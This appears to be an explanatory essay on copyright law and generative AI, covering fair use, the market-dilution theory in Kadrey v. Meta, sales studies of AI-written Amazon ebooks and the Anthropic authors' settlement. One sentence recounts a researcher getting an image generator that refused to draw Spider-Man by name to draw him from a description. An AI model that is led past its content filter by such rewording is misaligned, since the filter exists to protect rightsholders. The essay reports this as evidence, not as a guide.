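# Copyright as a protection for creative workers against generative AI, and as a means of slowing AI

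## What copyright covers, who owns it, and how it could restrain AI

Copyright gives the maker of a book, song, picture or computer program the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy it, adapt it and sell copies. Its economic rationale is that works cost more to create than to copy. A novel may take three years to write and cost almost nothing to duplicate, so without an exclusive right a rival could undercut the author from the first day of sale. But the right also makes readers pay more than the cost of making a copy, and people who want to build on an existing work may have to find its owner and pay. Lawmakers therefore limit what the right covers and how long it lasts, and they allow some copying without permission.

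Generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or code after learning patterns from very many existing works, has put those limits in dispute. To train a model, developers adjust its numerical settings using a collection of works, which they have to copy, and mostly they have done so without asking permission. Many creative workers (people who earn a living by making works) want copyright law to stop this or make developers pay for it, and some people with no stake in the arts want the same law to slow AI development overall. Dozens of US lawsuits were pending by May 2025, when the U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported that the courts had still not settled the matter on 5 November 2026. The first US appeals court ruling on whether training can be lawful without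 permission came only that September, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, and it concerned a legal search tool that generated no new text.

### Expression, ideas and style

Copyright protects particular expression, such as a specific sentence, melody or drawing. It leaves ideas, facts and methods free for anyone to use. The US statute codifies this older principle. In *Baker v. Selden* (1880), the Supreme Court let a rival copy the blank forms in a bookkeeping manual because nobody could use the manual's method without them.

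Copyright mostly doesn't protect style, which surprises many artists. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the law professor Matthew Sag (2023) discussed Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name was popular in prompts for image generators. Sag called it absurd that Rutkowski might own a certain way of painting fire-breathing dragons. But he thought the harm to Rutkowski was real, because tens of thousands of imitations were crowding the painter's own work out of search results. Another law professor, Justin Hughes, thought the line between style and protected expression was less clear. In his 2023 lecture *Intellectual Property and the Creatures of Generative AI*, he pointed to a 1987 judgment about two posters in which the court treated style as "one ingredient of 'expression'", and he expected AI imitation to push judges towards protecting very specific styles. Copyright already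 protects fictional characters. Hughes found that an image generator refused to draw Spider-Man by name but drew him when asked for a spider-based superhero in a red and blue suit.

Most creative workers, though, fear new works that do the same job as theirs for less money, and copyright has never given authors a right against competitors as such. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court allowed a games company to copy Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games, even though those games competed with Sega's. So the lawsuits over AI have largely targeted the copies developers made while building their systems.

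### Where an AI system copies

Copying starts when developers gather works. They scrape websites, download ready-made collections and license some material. Several have also used shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated books. One widely used collection, Books3, held 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers then filter and clean the files, sometimes removing the lines that name the author or owner. All of this makes copies, and in the U.S. Copyright Office's view, a developer has still made copies even if it deletes them after training.

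Training involves more copying, as developers move the collection to fast storage and feed it to the model in batches. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its guesses are random at first, so after "one of the most common" it is as likely to produce "watermelon" as "misconceptions". After each batch, the software adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, in the direction that would have improved the guess. Whether the finished weights contain copies of the works is disputed. Sag compared the model to a student rather than a scribe, and in 2023 described memorised passages as very rare faults. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Office that one image generator's weights took up 4 gigabytes, against some 80,000 gigabytes of training pictures, far too little to hold them all. Yet some works do survive in the weights. An image model given only the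 name "Ann Graham Lotz" returned a near-identical copy of a portrait from its training collection. Both observations can be right, because memorisation is most likely where a work appears many times in the collection. The Office says weights that retain substantial expression may themselves count as copies, so someone who only downloads the model could also infringe.

The output can also be a copy. Music publishers sued the AI company Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that its chatbot had recited the lyrics of "American Pie" when asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly. After reading the complaint, Hughes tried a similar request and got a very bad poem with little more than one line of the original. He attributed this to filters that the company might have added in response to the complaint. Such filters stop the recitation but don't change the training. Some chatbots also copy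 when they fetch a news article to answer a question and reproduce parts of it.

### The four fair use factors

In the United States, a developer who has copied without permission can still win by proving fair use, a defence that permits some copying. Judges decide whether it applies by weighing four statutory factors. No single factor is decisive, and judges do not simply count how many favour each side.

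- **The purpose and character of the use.** Courts favour a transformative use, one whose purpose or character differs from that of the original. Andy Warhol's foundation lost on this factor in 2023 because it had licensed his portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine, substantially the same purpose as that of the photograph he had worked from.
- **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Copying a news broadcast is easier to defend than copying a feature film.
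- **The amount used.** Google scanned millions of whole books for its search engine and still prevailed, since users saw only snippets of about an eighth of a page.
- **The effect on the market for the work.** A monitoring service that let subscribers watch ten-minute clips of Fox News lost, because the clips could replace the broadcasts.

Applied to AI, the first factor depends on what a model takes from a work. Sag argued that training is usually a "non-expressive" use, like indexing web pages or checking student essays for plagiarism, because a machine processes the whole text but no new audience gets to read the author's expression. He said this argument fails if ordinary use of the model yields infringing copies, and he saw no obvious argument to replace it outside non-commercial research. The U.S. Copyright Office disagreed with the premise, finding that training regularly does use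 expression. It also thought copying whole works was less clearly justified than in Google's case, because a search engine gives information about the books it has scanned and a generative model need not. But it accepted that large general-purpose models may need entire works in bulk, which could make copying that much reasonable if the purpose is transformative.

The fourth fair use factor concerns harm to the market for the original work. Under one theory, market dilution, that harm would include competition from a flood of AI output, even when no single item copies anything. *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026), a client note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the Copyright Office as placing particular emphasis on market harm. It adds that dilution is absent from the statute and not clearly established in controlling case law.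 The Office's views do not bind judges.

Sag considered it circular to count lost licence fees as harm, because every defendant in a fair use case could have paid for a licence, and the fee is owed only if the use is unfair. Rightsholders answer that a market in training licences now exists and that free copying destroys it. Their answer has grown stronger as developers have signed deals, though a deal may show only that the developer was afraid of losing in court.

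### How rights leave the people who make the works

A win in court goes to the rightsholder, the person or company that owns the copyright, which is often not the person who made the work. Under US law, there are two main ways someone other than the creator can own the copyright.

The first is the work made for hire. When an employee writes, draws or codes as part of the job, the employer owns the copyright from the start and is legally the author. The same can apply to a freelancer, but only for certain kinds of commissioned work, such as a contribution to a film or a magazine, and only if both sides sign a document saying the work is made for hire. For example, editors at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters write headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law in court decisions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*,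 recorded that the company owns the copyright in them, and the company sued when a start-up used headnotes to train its software.

A creative worker who owns a copyright can also assign it by signed contract, usually in exchange for an advance, a fee or a share of sales. Traditional recording contracts give the label ownership of the recordings. Novelists more often keep the copyright in name and grant the publisher an exclusive licence for certain uses, which US law treats as a transfer of that part of the right. An author can generally cancel a transfer after 35 years, which is a long wait for someone who is losing commissions now. This right to cancel does not apply to works made for hire.

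Whether licence money reaches a creative worker depends on the contract as well as on copyright law. A self-published novelist keeps all of it. A staff illustrator may have no claim to any, and a session musician who took a flat fee usually has none either. Many authors fall between these cases because their contracts predate generative AI and do not mention training, so author and publisher can each believe they hold the right to license the work for training.

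### Veto, price and risk

Copyright could restrain AI by a veto, by a price or by a risk.

A veto lets a copyright owner refuse the use of a work. It is strongest under an opt-in rule, where developers may use a work only after the owner agrees, and weaker under an opt-out rule, where they may use it unless the owner objects. Some countries weaken it further with a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission. A single refusal has little effect on a developer. Meta, defending its own training in court, said that no individual text materially contributes to a model's performance. If that is right, a model loses little when one novelist withholds a few hundred thousand words from a collection of trillions. The veto has force when many owners refuse together, or when one company controls a large catalogue.

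Copyright can put a price on the use of works through licence fees. Developers have begun to pay some, and OpenAI agreed in July 2023 to license material from the Associated Press. Fees can also come from a statutory licence, under which the law permits the use in return for a set payment and the owner cannot refuse. If, as Meta argues, an individual text contributes almost nothing on its own, its fee would be small.

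The risk for developers is that courts will award damages or issue orders against them. US law lets the owner of a work registered in time claim statutory damages without proving actual loss. These are normally $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so copying many works multiplies the total. Not all of the 196,640 books in Books3 would qualify, but if they did, the total would be between about $147 million and $29.5 billion. A developer that saw a one-in-ten chance of a $5 billion judgment would have reason to pay several hundred million dollars to avoid it, so the risk can have effects without any verdict. Judges can also forbid further use and order the destruction of infringing copies, but they have discretion over whether to do so. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, quoted by Hughes, had such powers in mind when she said that copyright was the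 one existing law that could "bring generative AI systems to their knees".

### Two aims that people run together

Supporters of these restraints tend to speak as though a rule that protects creative workers' incomes would also slow AI development, and vice versa.

Suppose a law made every developer pay $1,000 for each of 200,000 books, or $200 million in total. A company that spends $20 billion a year on computing would pay this without slowing its work on AI. Authors whose contracts gave them half would receive $500 a book, a modest gain in income. Now suppose instead that a judge ordered the same company to delete a model and rebuild it from books whose copyright had expired. This might delay the company by a year, but authors would receive nothing, and the rebuilt model could still write thrillers that compete with theirs.

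Some creators care more about being asked than about either result. Hughes made the most general version of their argument, that a practice can be "fair use" in law without being fair, and that training collections should rest on consent and adequate sharing of the benefits. A veto answers that complaint directly, whereas a statutory licence lets developers use the work without consent, however much they pay.

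Sag told the senators that copyright was "not a very subtle instrument" for addressing wider worries, including job losses and machines that escape human control. He is surely right, because liability depends on what a developer copied, and training a dangerous model on licensed text would not infringe copyright. But copyright may still slow AI down. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argued against liability by warning the Office that its cost would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of models. People who want to slow AI could cite that warning in support of liability.

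Opponents of a licensing requirement, a rule under which developers need rightsholders' permission before training and usually have to pay for it, make these main objections:

- Publishers, labels and studios own so many of the rights that they, and not creative workers, would collect most of the money.
- Only the richest developers could afford the licences, which would entrench them; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Office that competition would shrink to companies with their own trove of images or a deal with such a company.
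- Academic researchers, open software projects, libraries and amateur creators, who can neither pay nor trace millions of owners, would lose uses that harm nobody.
- Developers would move their training to countries with looser laws, such as Japan or Israel, so that the rule would cost the United States an industry without stopping the copying.
- Fees divided among millions of works would be too small to replace a lost living.
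- Companies could train on works that they own or that anyone may reuse, and the resulting systems would still compete with the people who had asked for protection.

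## Kadrey v. Meta and the flood of AI-written books

Market dilution is the one theory in US copyright law that addresses what most creative workers fear, a mass of new works that compete with theirs without copying them. The fullest statement of it by a judge came in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), which the authors lost. On 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Meta had made fair use of thirteen authors' books when it trained its Llama language models on them. In the same opinion, he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because the resulting products can badly damage the market for those works. He said these authors lost because they made the wrong arguments and brought no evidence for the right one.

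### Why the authors lost

The thirteen plaintiffs were mostly famous novelists, but they also included the comedian Sarah Silverman, who had written a memoir. They sued because Meta had downloaded their books from shadow libraries. Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But Meta found that publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for training. Individual authors held it, and no organisation could negotiate for all of them. Meta gave up on licences and used the pirated copies.

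Both sides asked for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury. Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, because people read a novel for its own sake but use a language model to draft emails, translate or write code. The first fair use factor therefore strongly favored Meta, and the authors could win only if the fourth, harm to the market for their books, decisively favored them.

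The plaintiffs relied on two kinds of harm, and Judge Chhabria rejected both. The first was that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert had got more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of it, even with prompts designed to extract the text. The second was the loss of licence fees for training, which Chhabria dismissed as circular, as Sag had done. The U.S. Copyright Office disagrees and accepts lost fees as harm in some licensing markets.

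The judge thought the plaintiffs might have won by arguing market dilution, but they had left that argument out of their complaint and their own motion. He raised it himself, and Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) describes him asking repeatedly at the hearing whether AI-made content could flood the market.

### The argument for market dilution

Chhabria started from the purpose of copyright, which is to give people a reason to create. A model trained on novels lets one person produce new novels in a tiny fraction of the time it would take to write them. Readers may buy an AI-written romance in place of a human-written one even if the two have no sentence in common, and if enough of them do, fewer people will find it worthwhile to write romances. This indirect kind of substitution was too small to matter in earlier fair use cases, which usually compared one work with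 one other work. Tools such as Google's book search could at most show people parts of the originals, whereas a language model can generate millions of competing books.

Judge Chhabria expected the damage to differ from one market to another. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson might not. He thought Agatha Christie's sales were safe, but that the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. News articles and gardening guides looked more vulnerable than memoirs, which people buy because of who wrote them. This makes a test case awkward, because the famous authors who can best afford to sue are also the least likely to be hurt by dilution.

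The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the theory about six weeks earlier, in a report released in May 2025. It based its argument on the statute, under which judges consider the "effect" of a use on a work's potential market or value. That wording does not limit the inquiry to effects that come from copied output. The Office expected authors to lose sales to AI-written books and to become harder for readers to find. It added that dilution can shrink royalties where creators share a pool, as on music streaming services. Its example was a man charged with collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. That is a poor example because the money came from faked listening, so we can learn little from it about whether real listeners will switch to AI music.

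The Office went further than Chhabria on style. It accepted that copyright does not protect style, but it counted the sales an author loses to AI imitations of their style as market harm. It admitted that all this was "uncharted territory". The report's status was also uncertain. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peek Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) noted in July that the Office had still issued only a pre-publication version, after the Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Office.

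### The missing evidence

A defendant who claims fair use has to prove it, so the burden was on Meta. Its expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books, or of other books in the training data, in the period shortly afterwards. The authors answered with a few pages of an expert report that cited articles about AI-written books appearing on Amazon. Chhabria found that these pages left four questions open:

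1. Could Llama write such books? Those on Amazon might have come from other companies' models.
2. Did the AI-written books compete in the same markets as the plaintiffs' memoirs, short stories and reportage?
3. How many sales did the competition cost, and would the loss grow as models improved?
4. How did the threat compare with the one the authors would have faced if developers had been unable to copy their books?

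The authors suing Meta said Judge Chhabria could infer harm to the market for their books, as an appeals court had done when publishers sued the Internet Archive for lending scans of their books. Chhabria replied that the harm in that case was obvious because the Archive had offered readers identical copies for free. To find harm from Llama, he would have had to assume that people could and would use it to write books, that readers would buy those books instead of these authors' books, and that training on copyrighted works had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. He called this speculation and ruled for Meta.

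The ruling applied only to these thirteen authors because the case was not a class action. The judge also described what evidence later plaintiffs should collect.

### 14,419 self-published novels

A year later, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addressed the second and third of those questions with sales data. The study covered self-published genre fiction ebooks on Amazon, mostly romance, fantasy, mystery and science fiction. Anyone can list a book there at almost no cost, and readers come back for familiar plots, so one would expect AI-written books to appear in this market first.

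The researchers started with self-published ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026 and dropped those that had hardly sold. From the rest they drew a random sample of 15,000, in proportion to the number of releases in each genre and period. Of these, 14,419 had usable sales records. They got the full texts from the books' authors, from libraries or by buying them. One of the five biggest US publishers supplied daily sales up to the end of June 2026. The researchers then used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check every chapter, passage by passage, for AI-generated text. No book in the sample carried a disclosure about AI-generated text.

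The table gives each group's share of the market over a launch period that runs from the first pre-orders to 90 days after release.

| Passages flagged as AI text | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A book with a lot of AI text sold worse than average, but there were many such books, and their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales, and eight titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon's cut.

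The important figures for the dilution theory are those for books with no AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, among such books that had sold at least one copy, launch revenue per title was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. A large number of unpopular AI books would lower the average for the whole market even if no human author lost a sale, but it could not by itself lower the average for books with no AI text. Revenue per title rose by 35% in the remaining genre, which combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI-written books had reached that genre last and in the smallest numbers.

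The researchers also found that books without AI text had a smaller lead over AI-heavy ones, by 8.5 percentage points in share of sales, in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. This fits the Office's point about shared pools, because a subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unknown book. But the sales data do not separate purchases from subscription reading, so this explanation remains a guess.

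### How much the sales figures prove

Some of the study's most striking numbers are inflated because its sample contains no books released before January 2023. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of titles selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold between the start of 2023 and the start of 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But the sample starts with only the first quarter's new books and adds more each quarter. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the total released would still have reached 13 times its starting level by early 2026. It actually reached 38.3 times that level, so releases did speed up, to an average of about three times the first quarter's number. The accumulation of books also makes the gap between title and revenue growth suspect. Books tend to sell best when they are new, so revenue per title will fall as a sample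 fills up with older books, even in a healthy market.

The comparison of 2023 and 2025 releases avoids this problem by giving every book the same launch period, so it is the better evidence. A fall in seven genres out of eight is hard to attribute to chance, but it could still have causes other than AI. The study acknowledges that it is observational, and genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. It argues that a general slump would have hit fantasy too, but this relies on a single genre, which might have had its own boom. The timing also doesn't fit neatly with AI as the cause. Revenue per title rose for all three groups in 2024, when AI-written books were already spreading fast, before it dropped below the 2023 level.

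Books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI-heavy books, and about 63% in those with the most. This is weaker evidence of lost sales than it looks, because these books' share of the top places would tend to fall as their share of the catalogue fell, even if no human author sold fewer copies.

Pangram, the study's AI detector, was very accurate on test material, wrongly flagging 0.04% of human texts and missing 0.14% of AI texts. But the study's "no AI text" group admits only books without a single flagged passage. If the 0.04% rate applied to each passage separately, a wholly human novel of 300 passages would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of landing in the middle group by mistake. Missed AI text may be the bigger problem. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes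 an earlier experiment with a chatbot that was fine-tuned, or given extra training, on one author's complete works. Pangram caught 97% of the excerpts that ordinary chatbots wrote but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. The 2026 study used a newer version of Pangram. If it still misses such text, some books in the "no AI text" group may be AI-written, and they could account for part of that group's fall in revenue.

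The choice of a 25% threshold matters less. With a cutoff of 10%, the AI-heavy group has 24.9% of titles and 15.2% of revenue, and with a cutoff of 50% it has 15.0% and 7.1%. In both cases its share of revenue is smaller than its share of titles. Other researchers will have trouble checking any of this because the publisher's sales data are confidential. The big publishers also have an interest in the outcome of the lawsuits.

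### More books, and the same number from human authors

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied a much larger part of Amazon and came to a milder conclusion. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, they found that new English-language ebooks rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran the same detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books from all of Amazon's categories. The share with AI text rose from about zero in 2022 to over 60% during 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues found a lower share partly because they excluded books that hardly sold, and many AI-written books hardly sell.

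Most of the new books drew little interest from readers. Books with AI text had an average of 5.9 customer ratings, compared with 81.9 for the rest. Reimers and Waldfogel put the gap at 61% after comparing books of the same category and release month and adjusting for time on sale. The AI books also had lower star ratings and worse sales ranks. Much of the gap arose because AI was used mainly by newcomers and authors whose earlier books had done poorly. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only 35% to 40% of the gap remained, and it was narrowing.

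They found no sign that human-written books were being crowded out. The number of such books and the number of ratings they received both stayed about the same. Authors who had been publishing before 2023 released more books from 2024 on. A later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that the number of books these authors released without AI text held steady, so the increase came from books that contained AI text.

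These results may be compatible with falling revenue in seven genres out of eight, because the two teams measured different things. An author can publish as many books as before and earn less from each. Reimers and Waldfogel also averaged the logarithm of each book's ratings, which reflects how a typical book does. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided total revenue by the number of titles, which depends heavily on bestsellers. Suppose nine novels earn $100 each and a tenth earns $100,000. If the tenth loses half its sales, revenue per title drops by almost half, while the typical novel earns what it did before. Both studies could therefore be right if AI-written books have mainly taken sales from successful self-published authors. The studies also cover different markets, since Reimers and Waldfogel included cookbooks, travel guides and books from traditional publishers.

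Goldberg and Lam (2025) provide better causal evidence from another trade. They studied an online image marketplace using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in sales and output where AI arrived with the change where it did not. They concluded that AI images crowded out the production of other images, and that the quality and variety of the images on sale improved.

A court would also have to weigh Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate that AI-written books made ebook buyers 7% better off in 2025, measured by how much the ebooks they chose were worth to them beyond the price. Meta could cite that figure in its defence, because judges may consider what the public gains from the copying. Chhabria thought gains that add to creative work counted most.

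### Is competition a harm that copyright covers?

Many copyright scholars think the sales figures are irrelevant. Sag (2026) writes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that "Copyright protects expression, not markets from competition", and the US Justice Department has taken the same view in the litigation against OpenAI. If an AI system helps someone write a different novel, that novel may win readers from existing ones, as any new novel may. Public Knowledge, in *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office’s Report on AI*, calls dilution a fringe theory under which too much creative work is a harm. Meta had told the Copyright Office much the same, citing *Sega v. Accolade*.

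Judge William Alsup, ruling in a case against Anthropic two days before the *Kadrey* decision, compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing authors and which nobody thinks copyright forbids. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because a class of schoolchildren cannot produce countless books with almost no effort. He is right about the scale, but that only shows that the harm is large, and the critics object that copyright isn't meant to prevent this kind of harm.

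The stronger reply is that fair use comes up only after a developer has made copies that would otherwise infringe. The judge is deciding whether to excuse those copies, and the fourth factor is their effect on the market for the work and on its value. On this reading, nobody is banning competition. A company that wrote a million novels with a system trained only on its own texts would owe other authors nothing, as Chakrabarty and colleagues say in a footnote. Chhabria distinguished *Sega* along the same lines. The games company in that case had copied code to learn how the console worked, which copyright does not protect, whereas a language model learns from the protected choice and order of words.

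Sag rejects that last step because he considers training a non-expressive use. The dispute about dilution therefore depends on the older dispute about whether training uses expression at all. A judge who agrees with Sag on that question will see AI-written books as ordinary competition, while one who agrees with Chhabria will see copiers using authors' own words to take their customers.

Sag also points out that Chhabria's discussion was dicta, remarks that did not decide the case. The Justice Department complained that he had written them without briefing on the subject. The authors had hardly argued the point, but Meta contested it at the hearing and a group of law professors did so in a written brief, and Chhabria answers both in his opinion. One trial judge's opinion does not bind other trial judges. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, told the court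 hearing the OpenAI cases that AI companies were wrong to rely on *Kadrey* at all.

Some opponents object more to the consequences than to the reasoning. Scenario, a company that makes an image generator, told the U.S. Copyright Office that counting competition with a whole class of works could "effectively ban the use of the technology". A post on the Mass Law Blog suggests that legislators could handle the problem better through collective or compulsory licences than judges can case by case.

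Chhabria did more than any other judge to promote the dilution theory, but he offers little support to anyone who hopes it will slow AI development. He called the idea that copyright would stop AI "ridiculous", because a developer that loses on fair use can usually pay for a licence and carry on. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and the $100 million it had considered spending on books is about 0.02% of the lower figure. Chhabria accepted that companies might "move somewhat more slowly" or earn somewhat less. He also thought that non-profit training, for medical research for example, might be fair use even if it caused some dilution.

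### Unlicensed training or cheap writing?

Chhabria's fourth question is the hardest and remains open. To show harm from copying, authors have to compare today's market with one in which developers trained their models without copyrighted books, not one without language models. Chhabria accepted that a model trained only on books whose copyright had expired might also produce novels in bulk. He presumed that it would write less well, and there was evidence for this in the case. Meta's staff had called books the best training material they could think of, because books are long, consistent and well written.

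The Amazon studies cannot settle this, because neither records which model wrote a book or what that model was trained on. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for traces of existing books in the 200 top-earning AI-heavy titles and the 200 top-earning titles without AI text. They searched for runs of five or more words that occur in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases made up 41.6% of the text in the AI-heavy bestsellers, 37.2% in those without AI text, and 19.1% in novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. Among the AI-heavy books, those with more of this shared language also earned more. But the two kinds of bestseller are much closer to each other than either is to the prize novels, so much of the overlap may be typical of popular fiction. One of the phrases was "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", which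 two romance writers could easily come up with independently. The researchers say their measure cannot show copying from any particular book.

The 2025 experiment is more relevant because it varied the chatbots' training. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked graduates of leading US creative writing programmes, and three chatbots, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 readers with creative writing degrees and 516 other college-educated readers compared human passages with AI ones without knowing which was which, making 10,920 judgments in total. When the chatbots were given only instructions and examples, the readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human passages. The other readers saw no difference in how well the style matched and thought the AI passages were better written.

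The team then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. They estimated that trained readers now chose the AI passage 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality, while general readers chose it 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality. Fine-tuning a model and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length.

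Training on an author's books therefore greatly improved a model's ability to imitate that author. But readers compared the model's passages with imitations of Han Kang by recent graduates, not with Han Kang's own writing. The passages were also only 450 words long, and a novel would need much more human work than the $81 covers. For the legal question, the experiment also doesn't show whether cheap generation alone is enough to take readers away. General readers preferred the writing of ordinary chatbots even without extra training on the author in question, but developers had very probably trained those chatbots on copyrighted books too. A court would need a comparison between two otherwise identical models, only one of which was trained on copyrighted books, and none of these studies made that comparison.

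On present evidence, AI-written books have probably cut the earnings of some self-published novelists, and most of that effect seems to come from how easy it is to produce a passable book. Better training data make the books better, and the best ones do the most damage, so unlicensed copying very likely accounts for part of the loss, though how much is unknown. If Meta had spent its $100 million on licensing every book it used, Llama would have been the same model, able to write the same novels, and romance writers would have faced the same competition. Writers whose books were licensed would have had some money to offset any lost sales.

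Many of the writers whose sales fell would have no copyright claim, because the AI system that took their customers never copied their books. A novel first published in 2025, for example, cannot have been in the training data of a model finished in 2024. Developers did copy older books by some self-published writers, but Reimers and Waldfogel note that people who publish outside the traditional houses often never register their copyright, which rules out statutory damages.

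## The Anthropic settlement: what authors were paid

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of books, the largest sum that authors have won from an AI company. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued the company in August 2024. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ruled in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that Anthropic could train its Claude models on the three authors' books without permission, but that it had no right to keep a library of pirated books. The company agreed to the settlement about two months later.

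### Lawful training, unlawful library

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. It started with the Books3 collection, then took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later grew wary of training on these files, and in February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get books. Turvey emailed major publishers once or twice about licences but did not pursue the conversations. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars buying millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

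Alsup judged the training, the scanning and the downloading separately. He called the training "exceedingly transformative". He assumed, as the authors argued, that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. But the authors did not allege that Claude had shown a user an infringing copy, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public. He wrote that authors could bring a different case if such copies reached users. He gave no weight to lost licence fees for training, or to competition from AI-written books, which he answered with his comparison to schoolchildren.

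He excused the scanning because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and the company did not share the files. In his view, copyright did not entitle the authors to a separate price for each format, even if they might have liked to charge more for digital copies.

Alsup ruled differently on the downloading. Anthropic had planned to keep the pirated files "forever", including those it had decided never to train on, so he treated the library as a separate use. Each pirated copy replaced one that the company could have bought. Anthropic later bought some of the same books in print, which Alsup said might reduce the damages but would not remove the liability.

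### Why Anthropic settled

The three authors had found six of their books among the pirated files. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, statutory damages for six books would total $900,000. In July 2025, Alsup let them sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in a qualifying book that Anthropic had taken from LibGen or PiLiMi. This multiplied the possible damages, because the final list had 482,460 works.

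| Rate per work | Basis | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Usual legal minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement, before costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Usual legal maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

A jury might well have found the infringement wilful, because there was evidence that the co-founder who downloaded LibGen knew the books were pirated. Alsup's order put Anthropic's annual revenue at over $1 billion, so even the usual maximum could have ruined the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*, Anthropic said it was under "inordinate pressure" to settle and might otherwise owe upwards of $1 trillion. A jury could have reached that figure only by awarding the top rate for all seven million files. That was unrealistic because many of the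 files were duplicates or not books at all, as Publishers Weekly explained, and many of the titles had no registered copyright.

The authors had reasons to settle too. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review Alsup's decision to allow a class action, and if it had won, each author would have had to sue alone. Judges have also questioned whether enormous statutory awards to large classes violate the constitutional right to due process. Finally, an appeals court might have overturned the finding on piracy. Chhabria had ruled in favour of Meta, which also took its books from shadow libraries.

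### From $1.5 billion to one novel

Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case and approved the deal in July 2026 in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The class's lawyers had first asked for $300 million, a fifth of the fund, and then for $187.5 million. She thought even the lower figure would be a windfall. She awarded them $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund, by taking the value of their hours at normal rates, about $27.1 million, and multiplying it by 3.75 to reward the risk they had taken and the result. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts the fee at about $2,953 an hour. Compared with the lawyers' first request, the smaller fee left rightsholders about $450 more per book.

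The novelist Courtney Milan calculated what remained for each book, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* published the calculation. The table shows it for one novel by a single author, whose publisher still holds the rights and takes the standard half.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
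| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named authors, $15,000 each | −$45,000 |
| Left for rightsholders | $1,377,538,692 |
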